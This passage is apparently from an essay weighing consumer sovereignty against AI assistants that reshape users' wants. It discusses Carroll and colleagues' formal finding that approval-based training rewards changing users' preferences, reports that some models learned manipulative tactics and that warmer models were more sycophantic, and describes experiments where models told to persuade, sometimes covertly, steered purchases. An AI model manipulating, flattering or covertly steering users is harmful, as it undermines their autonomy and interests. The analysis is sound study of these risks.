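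A customer who valued the product at 0.60 used to pay 0.50 and gain 0.10. She now pays 0.82, so she loses 0.22 by her old valuation and gains nothing by her new one. A customer who always valued it at 0.90 also pays 0.82, although nobody tried to persuade her. Customers' combined surplus, calculated from the example's numbers, falls by either measure, to about 0.016 by their new valuations and about −0.19 by their old ones.

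The same power can help consumers if someone other than the monopolist controls it. A designer who wanted to raise customers' surplus, measured by their old valuations, would persuade a few people on the edge of buying, so that the monopolist found it profitable to cut its price to about 0.27. Most customers would gain, but the few who were persuaded would lose. Dai and Koh also found that if the designer can control what customers learn about the product, information alone can do as much for consumers, by their old valuations, as persuasion could.

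These results concern a monopolist, and competition would limit how far an AI developer could raise its price. Many people also pay nothing for their assistant. If the price stays the same while the user's preferences change, as in Ruth's case, the standards can again lead to different conclusions.

### Explaining the change without new tastes

Some economists have tried to avoid the problem by denying that tastes change. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that tastes are stable over time and much the same in everyone. On their view, an economist should explain a change in behaviour by a change in prices, incomes, knowledge or skill. They admitted that nobody can prove this assumption directly and asked readers to judge it by how much it explains.

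Stigler and Becker's theory treats a household as a small factory. People buy concert tickets to get the enjoyment of music, which they produce from the tickets, their time and their own trained ear. Someone who hears a lot of good music becomes better at enjoying it, so the same amount of enjoyment takes less time and money. She listens more for the same reason that she would buy more apples if they became cheaper. Stigler and Becker called the trained ear "consumption capital" and said that music is beneficially addictive because listening to it builds up this capital.

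They applied the idea to advertising, in direct opposition to Galbraith. In simplified form, their equation is

Z = g(A) × x

where x is the quantity of the product, A is the advertising, and Z is what the customer really wants, such as prestige. If a jacket costs 10 and Tom believes it brings him 2 units of prestige, he is paying 5 a unit. If adverts convince him that it brings 4, he is paying 2.50. He buys because prestige has become cheaper, and his taste for prestige is what it always was.

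This account gives a definite standard for judging the result, but the judgment depends on whether Tom's beliefs are true. Stigler and Becker wrote that advertising may make the household believe "correctly or incorrectly" that it gets more from the product, and Tom will buy the jacket in either case. To know whether he is better off, we have to find out whether people do think more of him, which we can't learn from his purchase. The account still helps where it applies. If Ruth likes her assistant's agreement because she takes it for an expert assessment of her plans, we can ask whether the assessments are any good without deciding which Ruth should judge.

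Their treatment of harmful addiction may be even more useful here. They defined an addiction as harmful if consuming something now makes it harder to get the same benefit later. In their example, a heroin user's capacity for euphoria declines, so he needs more of the drug to get the same euphoria. If he is unwilling to go without, he takes more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria, with no change in his tastes. Something similar could happen to Ruth if she wants confidence and confidence takes practice in making up her own mind. Every decision she hands over leaves her with less practice, so she needs more conversations to feel as sure as before. Her use of the assistant would rise as the benefit fell. Stigler and Becker add that someone who foresaw this accurately and took the drug anyway is better off than if others had prevented him. Probably few people foresee it when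 they first ask an assistant for advice.

Becker and Murphy (1993), in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, also kept preferences fixed, but they included adverts among the things people have preferences about. In their theory an advert complements the product, as popcorn complements a film. It makes people want the product more, even if the advert itself is unpleasant. Economists call something a good if people would pay for it and a bad if they would need compensation to accept it. Chicago Booth's *Accounting for Tastes* describes Becker and Murphy's view that many adverts are bads that still sell products by stirring up envy, anxiety or guilt.

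Tom's jacket shows how this can happen. At first, having the jacket is worth 8 to him and going without it is worth 0. The adverts make him ashamed of his old coat, so going without is now worth −5. They also leave him a little self-conscious even in the new jacket, so having it is worth only 7. He would now pay up to 12, the difference between the two. He pays 10 and ends up at −3, but without the adverts he would have been at 0. Adding the company's profit of 1 gives a total of −2. That is worse than the −1 we got when judging by his old tastes, although on this account his preferences never changed.

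Becker and Murphy would reply that Tom agreed to the bargain. Viewers put up with adverts because they enjoy the programmes. Becker preferred to describe the programmes as compensation for watching the adverts. If Tom's favourite comedy was worth more than 3 to him, he was better off overall. Bagwell points out that this reply doesn't cover adverts people can't avoid, such as one on the side of a passing bus. Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, accepts their test and concludes that most advertising is a bad. He notes that an advert can complement a product by making people discontented with what they already own.

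An assistant could do the same by making its user feel worse about deciding alone. The willingness-to-pay test is hard to apply to an assistant because reassurance, nagging doubt and real help with a spreadsheet all come in the same conversation. Ruth's subscription shows at most that the whole bundle is worth its price to her. A developer would learn more by letting users switch the reassurance off and counting how many did.

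Bagwell mainly objects that theories of this type are hard to test, because so much depends on household production and preferences that nobody observes. Ruth's case raises a deeper difficulty. She may have one fixed set of underlying preferences in both January and December, which ranks every possible history of her conversations. That ranking would settle which year was better for her, but the only evidence for it is what she chooses and says, and she says different things in January and December.

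### Preferences that an AI system can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, start from the assumption that people's evaluations do change and that AI systems help to change them. Their starting point is the Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of decisions. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the system receives a reward. The usual approach to alignment trains a system on one fixed reward function that stands in for what people want. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a dynamic-reward version, which has five parts:

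- S is the set of states the outside world can be in.
- Θ is the set of conditions the person can be in. Each condition, written θ, covers whatever affects how she evaluates things, including her beliefs and moods as well as her preferences.
- A is the set of actions the system can take.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the transition rule. It gives the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ if the system takes action a when they are in s and θ.
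- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward function for condition θ. It gives the score that the person would assign to a step if she were in that condition.

Each condition has its own reward function, so a person in one condition can score events that happen while she is in another. For example, Ruth in January can be appalled at how she will be living in December.

In their main example, the system can show Bob conspiracy theories at each step, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which lets him return to his natural condition. In his natural condition, Bob rates being shown the material at −100 and being left alone at +10. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates being shown the material at +100 and being left alone at −100. The table shows what happens if the system shows him the material three times in a row. The last column gives the totals if it leaves him alone throughout.

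| Standard | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total | Total if left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's feelings at each step | −100 | +100 | +100 | +100 | +30 |
| His original preferences | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 | +30 |
| His preferences as a conspiracy theorist | +100 | +100 | +100 | +300 | −300 |

The system should always leave him alone according to his original preferences, but never according to his changed ones. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no way of acting is best under every set of preferences the person could come to have.

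Carroll and colleagues find that writing Bob's condition into the state of the world and using a single reward function for everything, much as Stigler and Becker would, doesn't remove the ambiguity. Someone still has to decide how that function scores a step that Bob hates in one condition and loves in another. The obvious choice is to use his feelings at the time, but that is already one of the contested answers.

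### Why approval can reward changing the user

A system that maximises the sum of a person's feelings at each step will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist if it counts three or more steps, even though judging each step by his feelings at that moment seems respectful, since he is the one living through it. If the system changes him, the first step scores −100 and each later step scores 100. If it leaves him alone, every step scores 10. Leaving him alone is therefore better over two steps, with a total of 20 against 0, but changing him is better over three, with 100 against 30.

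Bob can't protect himself by objecting more strongly. Even if his natural score for the first step were −10,000, the system would recover the loss after 113 steps. Carroll and colleagues study simple cases in which a person has two possible conditions and can't return to the first after leaving it. They prove that if the system can earn more approval per step in the long run after the change than before it, the best policy over a long enough period is to cause the change. This is because the person's first objection lowers the total only once, and the extra approval keeps adding to it.

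They also define an influence incentive precisely. They compare how the person's preferences change under a given policy with how those preferences would have changed if the system had done nothing. A training objective contains an influence incentive if every optimal policy for that objective alters the course of those preferences. The change may be a side effect of pursuing something else.

Recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to this moment-by-moment objective, because each click reflects the user's state at the time. Training on human feedback usually works differently, since raters compare answers after reading them. Carroll and colleagues liken it to judging the whole interaction by the person's final preferences, which creates an even stronger incentive to influence that person. Converting Bob is worthwhile even in a single step, because the converted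 Bob scores the interaction at +100, while Bob left alone scores it at only +10. They suggest that the same incentive could encourage a language model to flatter raters, sound authoritative or hide information from them.

Making a system more short-sighted removes some of these incentives, because it no longer gains from changing preferences gradually, but it also creates others. In one example, clickbait gets more attention today but leaves users disillusioned with everything the system recommends. A system that plans further ahead usually avoids the clickbait, while one that plans only one step ahead chooses it.

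A defender of moment-by-moment approval could accept the result and say that if Bob's feelings add up to +100, perhaps he is better off and our distaste for conspiracy theories is biasing our judgment. Carroll and colleagues answer that the sum is meaningful only if we can add a person's satisfaction across time and compare his different selves' scores. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. The scores also pose a practical problem, because natural Bob could exaggerate his objection to prevent the change and converted Bob could exaggerate his enthusiasm in reply, with no obvious limit.

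### Lock-in

The natural remedy is to judge everything by the preferences the person had at the start. This is meant to remove the system's incentive to change them, but it can reward the system for preserving or restoring them. The remedy works for Bob if he starts in his natural condition. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer measures his preferences, the system will do best by keeping him one. If he begins to have doubts, it will do best by winning him back, against his wishes at that point. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

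They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns, before treatment begins, what a user called Charlie wants. If Charlie approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even though he might have come to question them on his own. Measuring his preferences again every few months might not help, because the chatbot will have spent those months reinforcing the old ones. An assistant that updates its estimate of Ruth's preferences from her latest ratings has the same weakness.

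Judging welfare by a user's original preferences doesn't even guarantee that the system won't change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and he would hold to it even if it made him unhappy. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him to become a poet, and living as one makes him hate it. The assistant will keep pushing, because his original ambition is still the standard for his welfare.

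Lock-in is a problem for the authority claim as well as the welfare claim. Carroll and colleagues open with Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. Both instructions are hers, and the principle that the consumer should decide does not settle whether she can bind herself, but the assistant still has to either order the burger or refuse. Most of us would probably want it to order the burger if she has thought the matter over, and to remind her of the first request if she is only hungry. We would be much less comfortable with it ordering the burger if it had spent the previous month soothing her worries about her health because that made her easier to please.

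### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives that a designer might give a system whose user's preferences can change. They tried each on a few small examples, including Bob and the poet.

| Objective | Whose preferences judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each step | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
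| Initial | The person's at the start | Can lock her in or leave her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the system | Gives up on helping her improve on them |
| Constrained real-time | Hers at each step, with any influence ruled out | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic | Hers now, looking one step ahead | Misses delayed harm and limits what the system can do |
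| Privileged | One set that the designer picks as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| Unambiguous improvement | All those she could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

None of the eight objectives was satisfactory in general. Some allowed influence that the researchers thought plainly bad, and others made the system too cautious to be of much use. Most did well in some cases. Optimizing for moment-by-moment approval ruins Bob but rightly leaves the poet alone, whereas optimizing for initial preferences protects Bob but ruins the poet. A designer who tested an objective on only one kind of case could easily become overconfident in it.

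Carroll and colleagues proposed the last objective themselves. It allows a policy only if every self the person could become would consider the policy at least as good as having no system. Among the policies that pass, it selects one that can't be made better for any self without making it worse for another. This permits influence that every self would welcome, which might include a good tutor's. But in Bob's case some possible self objects to every active policy, so the system has to do nothing.

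A second example makes the problem harder. Diana is lying on the sofa, tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has energy, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired and doesn't want it. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the other system should leave Bob alone. But the two cases are mathematically identical, so any rule that uses only the scores and the transitions must treat them alike and will be wrong about at least one of them.

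If that intuition is sound, our judgement depends on something the scores don't measure. Perhaps exercise is good for people and conspiracy theories are not, or Diana sees her situation more clearly when she is energetic than when she is tired. As with the defence of teaching poetry, a developer that relies on reasons like these is making the kind of judgement that consumer sovereignty was meant to avoid.

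### What the model assumes

The model assumes that the designer knows every condition the user could reach, how each action would move him between them, and how he would score each step in each condition. Real developers have only ratings and clicks, which mix lasting preferences with moods and mistakes. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since the problem remains even with perfect information. That is fair for the choice of standard, but the same assumption means that nobody can use the model to estimate the size of a real influence incentive.

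The definition of influence also relies on a baseline in which the system does nothing, and it is not obvious what that baseline is for an assistant. If Ruth had not used this assistant, she might have used another or asked her sister. The baseline is easier to identify for a new product than for one that a whole office already relies on.

The examples prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it does. More importantly, the analysis concerns the policies that do best by each objective, which training may never find. An influence incentive means that training can reward changing the user, but it isn't evidence that any deployed assistant does so. Carroll and colleagues mention sycophantic chatbots and clickbait as examples of bad influence that fit their account, though both could have other causes. In later experiments, researchers trained language models on approval from simulated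 users, and some of the models learned manipulative ways of winning it. This supports the idea that training can find such strategies, but doesn't show that real people's preferences change as Bob's did.

The model also has no direct way to represent a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences and how they may change. Bob can score being shown conspiracy theories, but he can't directly score becoming a conspiracy theorist. People often have such preferences. Ruth might be glad to become more decisive through practice, but object if the same change came from being praised every day for a year. Carroll and colleagues suggest that reward functions could capture such views if they evaluated the move from one condition to another. This would not end the disagreement between Ruth's selves, because the assistant could shape these views too, which was also the weakness of Arrington's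 test.

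## Experiments on whether AI assistants create wants and shift values

Bob and Diana are hypothetical, but since 2024 researchers have run experiments that randomly assigned real people to different AI assistants.

An assistant might make people want more of the assistant, which is the loop that worried Galbraith. It might instead change what they value in other decisions, such as whether to resign, or change what they buy from other companies. Evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others. For example, a shopper can choose a novel that an assistant recommends without coming to care more about novels or the assistant.

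### Liking an assistant and wanting more of it

The fullest evidence on demand for the assistant comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They ran two trials with 3,534 UK adults in total, using a distinction from addiction research between liking and wanting. Liking is the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and wanting is the drive to seek it out or keep it going. The two usually rise and fall together, but wanting can grow while liking falls. A gambler, for example, may enjoy the machines less each month and still find it harder to stay away. Sales figures are therefore an unreliable measure of liking, because people may keep buying something they want after they have stopped liking it.

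Kirk and colleagues made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B using a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers added to a model's internal calculations while it writes. Adding the vector made the model joke, express feelings, claim experiences it had never had and take a friend's interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and impersonal. The versions ranged from the vector added at full strength to the vector subtracted at full strength, with the unaltered model in the middle. Users had little success talking the model out of the behavior the vector produced, though they often can when behavior comes from a written instruction.

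In the longer trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment also determined whether they discussed their own feelings and relationships or UK government policy, and whether the model could draw on their earlier conversations. In the shorter trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

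The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones. People answered on scales from 0 to 100. The figures are averages over the month, except for future companionship, which people reported at the end.

| What people reported | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| The AI was engaging | +7.4 |
| The AI was likeable | +5.4 |
| The AI was helpful | +0.2 (no detectable difference) |
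| Sad that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Felt connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Likely to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The averages don't show that the gap in liking between the warm and cold versions shrank over time. After the first conversation, people found the warm versions about 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. It narrowed because people tired of the warm versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points a session, and got used to the cold ones, whose ratings rose by 0.19.

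Wanting moved in the opposite direction. It was measured mainly by separation distress, meaning how sad people felt each week when the conversations ended. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) lists such distress among the established markers of attachment. Separation distress rose by about 2 points a week across the trial, and faster with the warm versions. Over the same weeks, people felt less understood by the AI, and this decline was also faster with the warm versions.

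People who had used the warm versions were more inclined to seek AI companionship at the end of the month, after adjusting for their answers at the start. A single session with a warm version had no detectable effect on this inclination a month later. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the AI someone uses may partly determine which AI they want later, which would make their preference endogenous, meaning that it is shaped by the product they use it to judge.

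The warm versions had no measurable effect on people's emotional health or on how lonely or connected they were. People left each conversation in a slightly better mood, but that advantage also shrank over the month. The pattern partly resembles Stigler and Becker's harmful addiction, in which use rises as the benefit falls. But the schedule fixed how often people talked to the AI, so nobody could respond to a stronger want by using it more.

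The rise in wanting should be interpreted cautiously. Separation distress was measured with a single question, and most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. It may therefore reflect the coming loss rather than a want that had grown throughout the month. The 5.8-point difference in future companionship is a gap between two groups, so it could arise partly because the cold versions put people off. People who talked to an AI for a month did end with stronger intentions than people who had one session, which suggests a real increase, but people were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

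Kirk and colleagues also tried to measure attachment through behavior. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to their AI or finish at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, and 44 percent did it. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as after a single session. However, people who had used the warm versions were, taken together, no more likely to say goodbye than those who had used the cold ones. This was partly because users of the coldest version said goodbye unusually often, though some of them may have done so only out of politeness.

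The averages also combine people who reacted very differently. About 45 percent came to like the AI more and to want it more, which poses no problem for defenders of consumer sovereignty. Another 23 percent wanted it more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues call this a sign of dependency and estimate that using a warm version instead of a cold one produced one extra case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 if the conversations were also about personal matters. The label overstates what they measured, because they sorted people by whether each trend went up or down, so someone whose liking barely fell could count as a case.

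Other results don't fit a simple story of manipulation. People preferred moderate warmth to extreme warmth, and the full dose produced less attachment than the half dose. They also judged the warm and cold versions equally helpful throughout, so their growing attachment did not lead them to overrate the assistant's usefulness.

The preference for moderate warmth is only partly reassuring, because the half dose, which people found most engaging, also most increased attachment and the intention to seek companionship. A developer that gave users the version they liked best would therefore have chosen the one that most increased demand for more. Kirk and colleagues also had another model score 100 AI models for relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 release scored a little over a quarter of the way to the full dose, and scores had been rising since 2023.

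Warmer assistants were also more sycophantic. In automated tests, the share of sycophantic answers rose from 37 percent at the coldest setting to 89 percent at the warmest, though these settings were slightly more extreme than those in the trials. The combination matches Ruth's assistant, which is both friendly and agreeable, but we can't tell from the trials which of the two traits makes people come back.

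### Memory and repeated use

There is little evidence so far that an assistant shapes its user's wants more if it remembers her. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people easily noticed when the model remembered them, but memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found it.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied personalisation more directly. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, analysed data from 992 people who spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days asking an AI for advice about their relationships. One group's model had no information about them, another's had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire. Personalisation did not make people feel closer to the model or find it more useful. After the first day, people with the personalised versions were less inclined to take the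 model's advice.

Feelings of closeness and ratings of usefulness and competence rose in all three groups over the five days. By the end, people also found it more acceptable to seek advice, care and friendship from a chatbot. These look like changes in what people want from AI and what they think is appropriate to ask of it. But the experiment had no group that went without AI, so it can't separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering questions about chatbots every day. The analysis also left out the roughly one in ten people who dropped out after the first session, and those who disliked the experience may have been more likely to leave.

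In two of the three groups, participants became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. In the group whose model used the questionnaire, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. This is the finding most relevant to Hayek, who expected other people's example to offset any one producer's influence on us. If people consult friends and family less often because they are used to asking an assistant, friends and family have fewer chances to offset the assistant's influence. The result needs repeating, since the difference between the groups was small and Akbulut and colleagues' explanation, that a model working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine, is a guess.

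The topic of a conversation may matter more than whether the assistant remembers it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, conversations about personal matters increased the intention to seek AI companionship by 7.5 points, more than a warm manner did. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke both influenced emotional dependence.

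### Values during and after a conversation

Ruth's decision about her job depends partly on what she puts first, such as her own career or the colleagues who would have to cover for her. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether a short conversation with an assistant can change such priorities when nobody has told the assistant to change them.

In one experiment, 200 American adults read three real requests for advice, one after another, and wrote a reply to each. In one request, someone had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying in a city that both partners liked. Before writing the second reply, 150 participants discussed the case with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. Each model had instructions to help people think, but not to argue for any values or recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written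 account of the considerations. All 200 answered a questionnaire about their values after each reply.

The main score compared personal focus (values such as achievement and independence) with social focus (values such as tradition and care for others). Compared with the people who only read, those who had a conversation shifted towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations), based on ratings from 1 to 6. Earlier experiments that openly tried to change people's values had effects of about this size. By the third request, which everyone answered without AI, the difference had nearly vanished.

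Most of the shift came from people giving more weight to success and influence, while their stated concern for others fell only slightly. Rahman and colleagues found no reliable link between how highly people rated the assistant and how far their values moved. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so extra time thinking about the case may explain part of the effect. The researchers also did not check whether the shift changed which option people recommended.

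A shift that fades by the next task can still matter if people act before it fades. If Ruth sends her resignation letter straight after talking to her assistant, her priorities may return to normal within the hour, but that won't restore her job. However, a shift this brief is no evidence that the assistant has turned her into someone with different values.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports longer-lasting effects from models with definite moral principles. One version of GPT-4o reasoned from moral rules, and the other from what would produce the most wellbeing overall. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the models before judging it, and two weeks after that they judged the dilemmas alone again. Harming someone would do more good overall in only half of the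 dilemmas, so the researchers could estimate each person's attachment to rules separately from their concern for consequences by comparing answers across the two halves.

Each model strengthened the outlook the researchers had built into it and left the other outlook roughly unchanged. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by d = 0.90 in their attachment to rules and 0.98 in their concern for consequences. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.73 means the average member of one group scores higher than about three-quarters of the other. Rahman and colleagues describe a similar result from an experiment by Teng and colleagues, in which five-minute chats with a chatbot designed to shift moral judgements had effects that lasted two weeks, while neutral chats had none.

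It is less clear whether these people's values had changed. Their final answers were about the same 20 dilemmas they had discussed, so some may have remembered a conclusion without adopting the principle behind it. Lyu and colleagues' second study, with 274 Americans, provides some evidence of a wider effect. After the dilemmas, participants considered 11 possible laws that the models had not argued for or against, including compulsory organ donation and mandatory vaccination. The rule-based model made people more attached to rules, and people more attached to rules were less willing to vote for any of the 11. The model that reasoned from consequences had no such indirect effect. These results combine two statistical links, and the researchers measured both moral outlook and policy views after the conversations, so they can't rule out that something else about the rule-based model lowered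 support for the laws.

### Purchases

The first experiment on AI shopping assistants, *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), was small and artificial. The researchers had 528 people in the UK talk to a GPT-4 assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels and say which one they would buy. They told the assistant to favour one book subtly and without lying. They estimated that about 36 percent of people would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other book. About 39 percent did not notice the steering, although the instructions had said the assistant acted for a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. Nobody bought anything, and no group used a neutral assistant.

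Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested the same idea with better controls. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of more than 5,000, believing they might receive it. People used either an ordinary search page or one of five leading models. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so 20 percent of people would be expected to choose a sponsored book by chance. In the last column, anyone who noticed no promotion counts as zero.

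| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

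Putting a shop inside a conversation made little difference by itself, but telling the model to persuade had a large effect that neither the labels nor the warning reliably reduced. This effect was similar for all five models.

Salvi and colleagues then offered everyone a dollar in place of the book. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. Persuasion had changed which book people chose without making them value it less or want a book more. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points among people who had used a persuasive model and by about 1 point among those who had used the search page.

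This is evidence that assistants can redirect a want someone already has, but we can learn little from it about whether they can create one. Werner and colleagues describe how an assistant might do so. Someone asks for help planning a weekend nearby, and the assistant mentions the poor forecast and suggests a short flight to somewhere sunny. But both experiments asked everyone to choose a book, so the results can't show whether an assistant makes people buy books they wouldn't otherwise have bought. The stakes were also very low. The books cost $7.40 on average, and about two-thirds of people preferred a dollar. People may have been easy to steer because they hardly cared which book they got.

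The way the models persuaded people is still a problem for Hayek's reply. He relied on competing producers to offset one another's influence, but a shopping assistant stands between the consumer and all of them. In Salvi and colleagues' transcripts, the tactics most closely associated with choosing a sponsored book were raising doubts about the other books and describing them flatly. Shoppers could still choose those other books, but they heard about them from a model instructed to promote the sponsored ones.

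### What the experiments mean for Hayek's condition

Hayek conceded that Galbraith would have a point if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want. If that means leaving people no room to resist, no experiment has shown anything close to it. Nearly four in ten people turned down the sponsored books when a model was openly pushing them, and the warmest companion was less popular than a milder one. But Galbraith needed only the claim that a developer can sway some share of users, and the experiments support it. The effect was modest for companionship and large when the choice hardly mattered to users.

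The deliberate influence in Lyu and colleagues' experiment lasted for two weeks, while the accidental influence in Rahman and colleagues' experiment barely outlived the conversation. The experiments differed in too many other ways to conclude from them that deliberate influence generally lasts longer. Lyu and colleagues' participants had about 49 exchanges each, spread over 20 dilemmas, and later faced the same dilemmas again. Rahman and colleagues' participants typically sent five messages about one case and then moved on to a new one. More practice or a more familiar test could explain the difference.

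A developer that wanted to influence its users could easily begin, since the researchers set the direction of the moral and shopping assistants with written instructions. But Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that a developer could also influence users without intending to. Developers usually collect ratings on single conversations, and the warm versions had their largest advantage in the first conversation. Training on such ratings would favour warmth because it appeals to users early, and attachment would develop later as a side effect.

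Competition may not correct this kind of influence. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which come from rival companies, all moved people towards personal focus by similar amounts. But the researchers gave all three models the same instructions, and the sample was too small to rule out moderate differences between them.

None of these experiments followed people for longer than about a month, so nobody knows whether the changes would grow, level off or disappear over years of use. None let people switch freely between assistants at their own expense, as customers can, or recorded whether the decisions people discussed with an assistant changed their lives. A longer trial would also need people whose wants no assistant has influenced, and they are becoming harder to find. A third of the participants in Kirk and colleagues' longer trial had used AI for companionship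 or emotional support in the previous year, so earlier assistants may have influenced even the answers they gave before the trial began.

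## Adaptive preferences: wanting what is available

In an old fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis, can't reach them, and tells himself they are too green to eat. La Fontaine, who retold the story in French verse, ended by asking whether this wasn't better than complaining. Perhaps it was, since the fox goes hungry either way but doesn't have to mind missing the grapes.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster argued that the fox posed a problem for utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. If wants are all that count, a vineyard owner who keeps the grapes to himself does the fox no wrong, since the fox thinks they are sour. But the fox thinks so only because he is convinced that he will never get any, so the owner can hardly use that opinion to justify excluding him.

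Elster called wants of this kind adaptive preferences. In the fable the fox also wrongly believes the grapes are sour, but the same difficulty would arise if he knew they were sweet and had lost his appetite for them because he could not reach them. The argument from user choice faces this difficulty too. If people are content with the assistants on sale because they have given up wanting anything better, their contentment is a poor reason to think the assistants are as they should be.

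Galbraith's producers enlarge people's wants until they fit the product, whereas Elster's fox shrinks his own wants until they fit his options, without any producer's involvement. In the earlier example of a country that made 50 units of goods while its people wanted 100, the people could also become fully satisfied by giving up half of what they wanted, with no increase in production. A created want appears in a company's records as extra use, while an abandoned want appears as fewer complaints or not at all. Both can happen to the same person. For example, Ruth's assistant may have given her a need for praise during the same months in which she gave up on getting serious advice.

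### Adaptation and its neighbours

Elster contrasted the fox, whose preference changed without his noticing, with someone who deliberately shapes her wants to fit her circumstances. He called this deliberate shaping character planning, and Stoics and Buddhists recommend something like it. A runner with a ruined knee who sets out to learn to love swimming is planning her character, and Elster saw nothing wrong with that. The table compares adaptation with character planning and four other processes that people easily mistake for it.

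| Process | What changes the want | Awareness | Who usually gains | If options widen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive preference | Finding that something is out of reach | None at the time | The person, who feels less frustrated | The old want often returns |
| Character planning | A decision to want what one can have | Full | The person | She can decide afresh |
| Learning | Trying something or finding out about it | Usually some | The person | She keeps what she learned |
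| Precommitment | Nothing: she limits her options to protect a want | Full | Her later self | The temptation returns |
| Addiction | Using the thing itself | Often partial | The seller, if anyone | The craving usually stays |
| Manipulation | Someone else's hidden influence | Little or none | The manipulator | The want may last as long as the influence does |

Adaptation is the reverse of precommitment, in which people change their options to suit their wants, as Alice did when she told her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Adaptation also differs from manipulation, because people can resign themselves to what is available without anyone influencing them. A government may gain a great deal from its subjects' low expectations without having done anything to lower them.

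The last column is the most useful in practice because other people can observe what it describes. Suppose a woman who can't afford her rent leaves the city for a village, and after two years says that she never really liked the city. Then she inherits some money. If she promptly prepares to move back, her fondness for the village was probably sour grapes. If she stays, she probably discovered that village life suits her. This sign is fallible, since her city friends may have moved away by then, and she may be staying because she has nothing to go back to.

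Elster had more trouble saying what makes the fox's case worse than the runner's. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, found three answers in Elster's book and rejected each as it stood. The first is that adaptation is a purely causal process, but a conscious plan also has causes. The second is that adaptation is unconscious, but so is the onset of hunger or tiredness, and nobody thinks those wants are suspect. The third is that drives shape adaptive preferences, while meta-preferences guide character planning.

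Colburn answered this last suggestion with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman raised to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, but she wants even more to be rid of such disobedient feelings. If she suppresses her dislike of washing dishes, she does so because of a meta-preference, so the change should count as character planning. But her wish to be obedient may be the preference most adapted to her circumstances.

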